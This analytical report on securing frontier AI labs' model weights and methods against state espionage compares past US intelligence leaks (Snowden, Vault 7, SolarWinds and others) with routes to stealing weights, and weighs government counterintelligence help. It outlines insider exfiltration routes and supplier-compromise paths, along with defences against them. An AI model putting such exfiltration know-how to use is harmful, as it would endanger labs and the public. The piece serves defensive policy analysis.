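Staff at both AI labs and intelligence agencies can legally reveal some secrets to report wrongdoing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects employees who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. An intelligence officer can go to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress. Neither route allows publication, so the risk to secrecy is small. A lab may become more secure if an employee can safely report that its model weights are badly guarded.

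California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights, though they may remove details that would help an attacker. They must report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a spy secretly copying a model would not by itself trigger that duty.

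Companies that sign the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act agree to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. The US attorney general can delay disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. The American rule already covers Meta and Google's parent company, and would cover OpenAI and Anthropic once they were listed.

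Agencies must report significant failures to the congressional intelligence committees, but they can do so in secret. A lab therefore has more trouble hiding a theft it knows about. Disclosure may embarrass the company, but it gives other labs a chance to protect themselves.

### What a counterintelligence service adds

A company mostly sees what happens on its own systems and premises. It might notice that an engineer has copied unusual files, but it would probably not know that he had dinner with a foreign intelligence officer. It could not legally tap the officer's phone.

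A case at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines, shows how the state can help a company catch a spy. In 2017 one of the company's engineers accepted an invitation to speak at a university in China. The FBI learned that Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, was behind the invitation, and alerted the company. The engineer agreed to cooperate, stayed in touch with Xu and sent him material prepared for the purpose. Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer, then travelled to Belgium to meet him. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

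GE could supply the engineer and the documents, but it could not have identified Xu from his communications, had him arrested in Belgium or brought him to Ohio for trial. It would also have had little reason to suspect an ordinary-looking invitation to give a talk.

A counterintelligence service can sometimes learn what the other side plans to steal next. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a Soviet intelligence officer, gave France about 4,000 documents on the Soviet programme for stealing Western technology. The documents named more than 200 officers who worked on the programme and described what the Soviets had obtained and what they still wanted. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983. According to Gus Weiss, an American official involved in the response, the CIA also arranged for the Soviets to obtain faulty designs and components. A lab that knew which of its methods a rival most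 wanted could concentrate on protecting those.

Such warnings can be very valuable even if the service misses many operations. Suppose a state runs ten independent operations a year against a lab, each with a 5 percent chance of success. The lab has about a 40 percent chance of at least one theft that year. If the service warns it about five of the operations in time to stop them, the chance falls to about 23 percent. To get the same benefit from its own defences, the lab would have to halve every operation's chance of success.

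A counterintelligence service may know about an operation against a lab and not warn it. If the information came from an agent inside the foreign intelligence service, the lab's reaction to a warning could expose him. The FBI also has many other companies to protect. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, notes that the bureau was once opening a new counterintelligence case related to China every 12 hours. He describes its successes in protecting AI secrets as mostly reactive, with spies caught after they had got in.

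### Hiring former intelligence officers

Labs have started to hire people with some of this expertise. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. If they all stayed, they make up about 1 percent of its staff. Some companies pay former intelligence officers $500,000. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

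Former intelligence officers know how foreign intelligence services approach people, and can teach researchers to recognise a suspicious job offer or conference invitation. They can also investigate staff using the lab's own records, usually without a warrant, because American employers can generally monitor work computers. But they lose their legal powers and access to current intelligence when they leave government. If a lab's investigators suspect that an employee is meeting a spy, they need the FBI to follow the spy.

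### Government help in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing companies to secure the most advanced models. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help. This could let labs check for foreign intelligence contacts that no commercial background check would find. The administration offered to help vet staff only a week before its export order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees.

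The government has also begun to share more of what it knows. By July it had agreed to give companies information about distillation, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, by Shepard and Eastland. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a public warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). According to the warning, the companies spread their requests across several providers and buy access through a grey market of middlemen known as "transfer stations". If a lab blocks one route, their software switches to another. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

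A single lab would struggle to see this pattern because it sees only the requests that reach it, so the advisory urges labs, cloud companies and resellers to share intelligence. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* lists another recommendation, that labs subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation so that the answers are less useful as training data.

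This resembles the faulty designs that the CIA reportedly fed to the Soviets, and a lab can do it without any special legal power. But the advisory warns that the distillers check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. A lab that suspected the wrong account would also give bad answers to an honest customer.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing channels don't reliably carry warnings about AI incidents between competing labs. Classified warnings are especially hard to pass on because the recipients need clearances. The paper suggests helping labs obtain facility clearances, which allow a company to hold classified information, or running selected government checks on researchers without granting a full clearance. The second option could be quicker, but researchers without a clearance still couldn't read classified warnings.

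Several proposals would assign this work to a permanent institution. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls for one federal agency to take the lead and for labs to receive regular classified briefings. It adds that Chinese hackers who target unreleased models could learn more about them than American officials know. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for a centre to pool information about AI threats.

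Most of this help is voluntary and recent. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a White House group on advanced AI, which builds on a voluntary accord that technology executives signed with the president on 29 September 2026. In October he warned that companies and the government both "need to be wary" of espionage (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). To show how far people would go to catch up with the United States, he cited the arrest of OpenAI's Saudi engineer. Prosecutors later said they knew of no evidence of spying.

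### Threatening the thief's government

A state can also try to deter theft by threatening sanctions or other retaliation. Gekker and colleagues complain that the United States has never made clear what it would do if a foreign government stole a model's weights, and that no office is responsible for deciding. They recommend a detailed secret policy and a shorter, vaguer public warning. They acknowledge that a public warning could reveal to adversaries which models are most worth stealing.

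Labs may have an advantage over agencies because governments generally expect one another to spy on their intelligence services, but don't all accept spying for commercial gain. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies, but they made no such promise about government secrets. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement, so its protection was limited at best.

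The same distinction may not protect a model with military uses, which a foreign service could treat as a legitimate target. Retaliation is also expensive, because the other country can retaliate in turn. Shepard and Eastland report that the US Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation in July 2026, and that China promised to respond in kind.

### Ro Khanna's letters

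On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for details of their defences. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Alper in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report translated into French.

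Khanna wrote that national security had never depended so much on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. He warned that China could erase the American lead by stealing one advanced model, and that a hostile non-state group could use such a model to endanger humanity.

The letters asked for the evidence that outsiders most need. But Khanna, as the senior member of the minority party on the House committee on China, couldn't force the companies to answer. If they did answer, they would have good reason to do so privately, because attackers could use a public list of detected attacks to work out which of theirs had gone unnoticed.

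### Britain and China

The gap between agencies and companies is narrower in Britain. Section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to take or disclose a trade secret without permission on behalf of a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Prosecutors need only prove that the defendant ought reasonably to have known he was acting for a foreign power, whereas the American law requires that he knew or intended that his act would benefit one. The British standard would help prosecute a researcher who ignored obvious signs that his client was a front for a foreign intelligence service.

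The act's most serious offence, which carries a life sentence, covers information restricted to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The wording isn't limited to information the government owns, so it might cover a lab's most dangerous model. Neither offence would apply to a researcher who simply told a friend at another company about a method, because both require a link to a foreign power.

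China supports its labs' secrecy in a different way, by restricting travel. Its law on state secrets can cover science and technology, and people who handle such secrets need permission to travel abroad, sometimes after they leave the job. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported the next month that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

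DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so the travel restrictions on its staff make sense only as a way to protect what they know. The restrictions would make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to approach a researcher at a conference. They also cut researchers off from colleagues abroad and could lead talented people to work elsewhere. An American lab couldn't lawfully hold its employees' passports to stop them travelling, and would probably lose many employees if it tried.

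### Whether top-level protection needs the state

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that only a government can protect the most important AI secrets from a state that makes stealing them its top priority. His reasons are that a government can investigate staff intensively and imprison leakers, and that the NSA knows how states attack. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China would probably still succeed even after a private crash programme, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10 percent. This is one person's estimate, made before anyone had tried such a programme.

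Gekker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about SL5, without proposing that the government take over the labs. They think companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active help from the national security agencies. Counting from early 2026, that would be 2031 at the earliest, while the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

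The agenda draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI security for labs and governments, and it discloses that its recommendations could bring Irregular more business. RAND had independent reviewers check it for this kind of bias. No company can legally do what the FBI did to catch Xu, so the case for government help with counterintelligence doesn't depend on the authors' judgement.

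Nevo also proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command test the labs' defences by attacking strategically important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and the login details of real employees. Such tests could show whether an expensive defence works, which a lab can't easily learn from commercial testers who lack a state's tools. They would also give government hackers detailed knowledge of how to break into the labs, so a leak from the testing team could be disastrous.

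Arnold wants the state to go further and treat the riskiest models, and the methods behind them, as state secrets. He would require clearances and government-audited data centres only for these models and leave low-risk ones almost entirely unregulated. His view carries some weight because he has written extensively about the harm caused by excessive government secrecy.

Even a limited system would give a few officials and executives control over the most capable models, with fewer outsiders able to notice if they misused them. More than 20 technology companies made a related argument in a July 2026 letter defending open models. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* quotes their warning that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Some signatories profit from open models. The letter concerned company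 secrecy, but the problem would be worse if revealing a failure were a crime.

Governments have used secrecy to hide failures. After an American bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued for the accident report. The government refused, saying the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed almost nothing about the equipment. A government that classified a lab's models could similarly hide a dangerous fault from researchers who might fix it.

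State control could also drive away staff. Homeland Security News Wire reported that, before the June export order, officials considered barring foreign employees of American labs from the most advanced models but dropped the idea after companies objected. Gekker and colleagues warn that very strict personnel rules can slow research and make an organisation less attractive to talented people.

These dangers come mainly from government control over who may use, study or discuss a model. A government would need much less of that control to share warnings, vet a few dozen people who can copy the weights, and investigate foreign spies. A sensible government could start with these measures and reserve classification for a model whose theft would be catastrophic.

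Sceptics reply that American agencies had every one of these powers and still lost important secrets, a record that Aschenbrenner himself calls imperfect. Aldrich Ames, one of the worst traitors, worked in counterintelligence. This is a good reason to doubt that government help would make a lab safe, but it doesn't show that the help is useless, because nobody knows how much more the agencies would have lost without these powers. The powers also work much better against some thieves than others. The threat of prison can deter an engineer who wants to stay in San Francisco, but it is unlikely to deter a hacker in Beijing whose government will never hand him over.

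## Which agency losses would also have taken model weights

Six American losses between 2010 and 2020 test the pessimists' third step, the claim that a lab's problem is at least as hard as an agency's. For each loss, the question is whether labs share the condition that let the thief succeed. A thief who succeeded because thousands of people could open the same documents would have failed to take model weights, which nobody reads, but one who succeeded because he ran the servers might have taken them easily.

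### Chelsea Manning and widely shared documents

Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who copied diplomatic messages in Iraq, leaked more than 700,000 secret items in all, according to MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014). In its charges, the U.S. Army (2011) listed one Iraq database with more than 380,000 records.

Manning needed no special technical access, because the military had deliberately opened its databases to its forces. A senior Defense Department official told the Senate that "we took a risk", as quoted in Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011). The U.S. State Department testified that it sent its material to more than 65 agencies.

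The same kind of access at a lab would have produced the weights only if ordinary staff could open the file. The file would also have been harder to move. Manning copied material to compact discs, which hold about 700 megabytes each. That is enough for a very large number of short reports, but even the 125-gigabyte version of a one-terabyte model would fill about 180 discs. A single modern memory card could hold it.

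Algorithmic insights have no such protection. If a lab keeps most of its code in one shared store, as Reuters' sources said OpenAI did, an employee with ordinary access could copy methods from projects they have never worked on.

After the leak, the Defense Department found that units in the field relied too heavily on portable storage and that it had limited ability to monitor users. According to DVIDS, the military's news service, the department disabled copying on nearly 90 percent of its classified computers.

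### Edward Snowden and administrator access

Edward Snowden began copying NSA files in July 2012, more than a year after the department announced that repair. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) puts the total at more than 1.5 million documents. Snowden, a contractor who maintained computers in Hawaii, started with ordinary downloading tools that the NSA provided for administrators. He then used his privileges to search colleagues' personal drives, and asked several colleagues for login details to open files he couldn't reach.

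Snowden's job included moving large amounts of data between servers, so the volume of his copying didn't trigger an alert. A fellow administrator noticed that his personal drive was unusually full, but Snowden gave an explanation that fit his duties.

The committee didn't interview Snowden or his colleagues, and journalists who worked with his documents have disputed its hostile account of him. Its description of the copying is more reliable because it is based largely on the NSA's technical investigation.

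Labs have people in the same position. Training software regularly saves copies of an unfinished model, and engineers move these very large files between storage systems. If an engineer sent an extra copy to the wrong place, the transfer might look like routine work.

Snowden's theft was also comparable in size to a theft of model weights. The committee says the documents would make a stack more than three miles high. At a tenth of a millimetre per sheet, that is about 48 million pages, or roughly 145 gigabytes of plain text.

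He still had to carry the files out of the building on portable media. When he changed jobs in 2013, his new desk lacked the computer setup he had been exploiting, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours. Securing most computers does little good if a thief can still use an unsecured one.

The NSA responded with 40 measures against insiders. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2016) audited seven of them, and FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that four were fully or partly in place, including a rule that two people must be present for some kinds of access. According to Federal Times, the inspector general concluded that the programme "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing the risk from insiders. Three years after the loss, a rich agency had not finished work of the kind that RAND expects a lab to complete in six to 12 months.

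### Vault 7 and the forgotten session

Joshua Schulte, a developer in the CIA's hacking unit, took the agency's hacking tools just after losing his administrator privileges. He had restored his own access to a project he no longer worked on. His managers noticed, warned him and moved administrator privileges to another division, but before the move he had secretly opened an administrator session on a server.

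On 20 April 2016, after the other developers had left the office, Schulte used that session to get his privileges back, copy archives from the backups and delete hundreds of log files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* says the loss cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is wide because nobody was monitoring what users did on that network. Developers shared administrator passwords, could look at old data indefinitely, and faced no effective controls on portable media. Yet the network had been certified and met all the agency's requirements at the time. A lab that passes a security assessment could have similar gaps.

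Backups make weights vulnerable to this kind of theft because a lab might carefully guard the copy it uses to serve customers but neglect an older one kept in case a server fails. A rule requiring two people to approve any copying from backups could have stopped Schulte, who worked alone, but only if an administrator couldn't switch the rule off.

One detail of the case favours the labs. The CIA judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the network's Gold folder, which held the final versions of all the tools. The folder was better protected than the rest and, at several terabytes, harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools even though Gold contained newer ones that were easier to exploit.

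Of these cases, this one comes closest to testing whether size protects a secret, because smaller collections on the same network leaked while a large one apparently didn't. But Gold was also better guarded, so we can't tell whether its size or its security mattered more. If Schulte really took 34 terabytes, a few more would hardly have stopped him. Prosecutors later said he had copied the unit's entire development archives, which may or may not have included Gold.

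### What Harold Martin carried home

Harold Martin worked for at least seven contractors and held clearances up to Top Secret, with access to compartmented information. He took classified material home from the late 1990s until his arrest in August 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. Lawfare reports that the documents came from the NSA, the CIA and two other organisations. One document described a military operation that he had no part in and no need to know about.

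The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016) gives 50 terabytes as a conservative estimate of everything on the dozens of computers and storage devices that agents seized. Accounts of the case often say he took that amount, but officials had not yet worked out how much of it was classified or where it had come from. Even so, a one-terabyte model would be only a fiftieth of that size, so size alone would not have stopped a man who could carry storage devices home.

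Agents also found a Top Secret email in his car. On the back, someone had written notes about the NSA's classified computer systems that explained basic ideas as if to an outsider. A researcher could describe a training method in similar notes.

According to DW, the judge saw no evidence that Martin meant to pass anything on, so his hoard shows that the material could be taken out, but not that a foreign state received it. Another NSA employee, Nghia Pho, received 66 months in prison for removing what the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention* calls "massive troves" of classified information.

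### The Shadow Brokers and tools in use

In August 2016, an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began trying to sell NSA hacking tools, and it later published many of them. Martin came under suspicion as the source, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to nine years in prison for stealing secret documents* (2019). But the court filings of October 2016 did not explicitly connect him to the group, as the Greenfield Recorder (2016) noted. Reuters reported at the time that investigators were also considering whether an NSA operator had carelessly left the tools on an outside computer during an operation and Russian hackers had found them.

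If an insider took the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers released, the case resembles Schulte's, and an insider at an AI lab could take both weights and insights the same way. If hackers found the tools on an outside computer, the loss came from using them, because an agency has to send a hacking tool onto machines it doesn't control, where somebody may catch it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec suspected that the group had rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack.

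A lab mostly avoids this risk unless it gives a customer the weights, as Mistral did. A lab's insights are more exposed, because a released product can reveal some of them.

A theft can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the owner. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used one of the stolen tools to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier that protected anyone who had installed it from that tool, but no comparable fix exists for stolen weights.

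### SolarWinds and trusted suppliers

In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update. The White House later said the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

SolarWinds supports the argument from agency failure less than the other cases do. The known government victims were mostly ordinary departments, such as the Treasury, and the Justice Department said it had no indication that the hackers had reached classified systems. As far as the public knows, keeping those systems separate protected them.

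The same method could easily be used against labs. Situational Awareness lists malicious updates among the things states have already done to leading technology companies. The SolarWinds hackers viewed source code at Microsoft and downloaded some of it, and they would probably have taken something similar from a lab. In 2026, both the Hacktron and the Cathedral researchers got into an AI lab's systems through another company's software.

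The hackers could have reached weights this way if the infected program had run on the servers that held them. A limit on outgoing data would still have slowed the theft if separate hardware had enforced it. A rule that servers run only signed programs would not have been enough, because SolarWinds had signed the infected update. Under the SL5 draft, the lab would also have to test the program before signing it, but its testers might have missed the hidden code, as SolarWinds did.

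A supplier can also lose a customer's secrets. Jeffrey gives the example of the F-35 fighter in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies working on the aircraft and used that access to reach others. A lab that shares its chip designs or training code with contractors runs the same risk.

### Comparing the six paths

| Case | Condition that made the loss possible | Would the same path reach weights? | Would it reach insights? |
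|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | Many people could read the documents | Only if ordinary staff can open the file | Yes |
| Snowden | Administrator access and a computer that could write to portable media | Yes, if one administrator can copy the file alone | Yes |
| Vault 7 | An open administrator session and accessible backups | Yes, through a backup copy | Yes |
| Martin | Material could leave the building unnoticed for years | Yes, if he could copy the file to a portable drive | Yes, even as handwritten notes |
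| Shadow Brokers | Disputed: an insider, or tools left on an outside computer | Yes for an insider; otherwise only for copies outside the lab's control | Yes for an insider; otherwise only what a product reveals |
| SolarWinds | Customers trusted a supplier's update | Yes, if the program runs on servers that hold weights and can send out enough data | Yes |

Of the conditions that allowed the agency losses, only broad permission to read applies poorly to weights. Administrators, portable media and suppliers threaten weights as well as documents, because each can expose a file without anyone needing to read it.

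But nearly all the entries under weights are conditional, and a lab can address most of the conditions with two-person approval, a ban on portable drives near the servers and a cap on outgoing traffic. An agency can use the same measures for material that few people need, such as Gold, but it can't apply them nearly as strictly to reports that analysts read every day.

### Thefts that never became public

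The public learned of Snowden's leak, Vault 7 and the Shadow Brokers because somebody published the material. The CIA admitted in its review that it noticed the Vault 7 theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The agency thought it might still be unaware of the theft if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet, and it said the same of the vast majority of data on similar systems.

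Publicly known cases are a biased sample. Someone who leaks to the press wants documents that readers will understand, whereas a foreign intelligence service may prefer a working tool it can use in secret. The public record therefore probably overrepresents document thefts, which are the least comparable to thefts of weights, and the missing cases could be more worrying for a lab than the known ones.

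Jeffrey, who runs the research group Palisade and once worked on security at Anthropic, says most attacks by states go undetected. His evidence is that most targets on leaked NSA lists never appear in public reports of break-ins. This evidence supports a weaker claim, because some targets may have discovered the attack and kept quiet, and the NSA may have failed to get into others.

Successful protection is even harder to see. Suppose an agency guards 1,000 secrets and suffers one embarrassing loss a year. The average secret still has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving the year. But suppose only ten of the secrets are worth a state's best efforts to steal, and half of the losses fall on those ten. Each of them has about a 5 percent chance of being lost in a year. A lab's best model is like those ten secrets, so the agency's overall loss rate would make the lab look much safer than it is.

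Agencies also lose more secrets because they have more worth stealing and have been targets for longer. Foreign intelligence services have spent decades trying to get into the CIA, while most labs became important targets only recently. This makes the agencies' record look worse than the labs' even if both defend equally well, but the difference will shrink as models become more valuable.

The record may also make the agencies' defences look stronger than they are. Intelligence agencies were exempt from the baseline cybersecurity rules that applied to the rest of the US government, and Senator Ron Wyden called the exemption a mistake after reading the Vault 7 review. He could read it only because prosecutors had used an excerpt as evidence in court, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Other agencies may have written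 equally critical reviews that no trial has made public.

### Secrets that seem to have held

Some agency secrets have lasted for decades, including a few that could be told in a short conversation. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that two people could send each other secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. By 1974 his colleagues had found practical ways to do it. GCHQ revealed this only in 1997, but American academics had published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, so the agency had exclusive knowledge for at most about six years.

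IBM, a private company, kept a similar secret for about 16 years. In 1974, while designing a cipher, its researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now known as differential cryptanalysis. The NSA already knew about it and asked IBM to say nothing. IBM made its cipher resistant to the attack without explaining why, and the method did not become public until two Israeli academics published it around 1990. This is an encouraging precedent for labs, because IBM protected a valuable technique while other people used the product that depended on it.

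The CIA and West German intelligence hid a secret inside a product for even longer. From 1970 they secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, and weakened some of the machines so they could read customers' messages. Newspapers reported suspicions in the 1990s, but the full story came out only in 2020. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, perhaps because they had guessed the secret.

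In all three cases, only a small group needed to understand the secret. Customers could use IBM's strong cipher or Crypto AG's weak one without knowing what made it strong or weak. Model weights have the same advantage, but a training method has it only partly, because the engineers who apply it have to know it.

These examples are also a biased sample, because somebody eventually chose to reveal them. Decades of public silence don't prove that no foreign service knew, as the Soviet agent at Bletchley Park shows. And GCHQ's mathematicians did not get job offers from rival codebreaking agencies every few months, as AI researchers do from rival labs.

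### Where the third step holds

The cases support the third step most strongly for algorithmic insights that a lab keeps in shared code and documents. Every path in the table could expose at least some of these insights, and the labs have weaker vetting and fewer legal powers than the agencies that failed. The cases support the step less strongly for a method that only a few dozen people know, because GCHQ and IBM kept such secrets for many years. But Klaus Fuchs also belonged to a small group, and a state needs to recruit only one member.

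For weights, the answer depends on what "easier" means. With today's security, the third step is plausible, because OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly not clearly reached SL3 by December 2026, and a dishonest administrator or an infected update might still reach the file by an unguarded route. With the best security each side could obtain, the cases give the third step little support, because a lab could remove most of the conditions that let Snowden, Schulte and Martin succeed, without stopping anyone from using the model.

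Removing those conditions would not show that the lab could stop a top-priority state operation. Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Martin were insiders, whom RAND places in the same class as criminal groups, and nobody has established who was behind the Shadow Brokers. Of the six, only SolarWinds was clearly a state operation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, guessed that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on it, which would match the size of operation in RAND's top class. The infected update was in use for about nine months before a security company that was also a victim discovered the attack.
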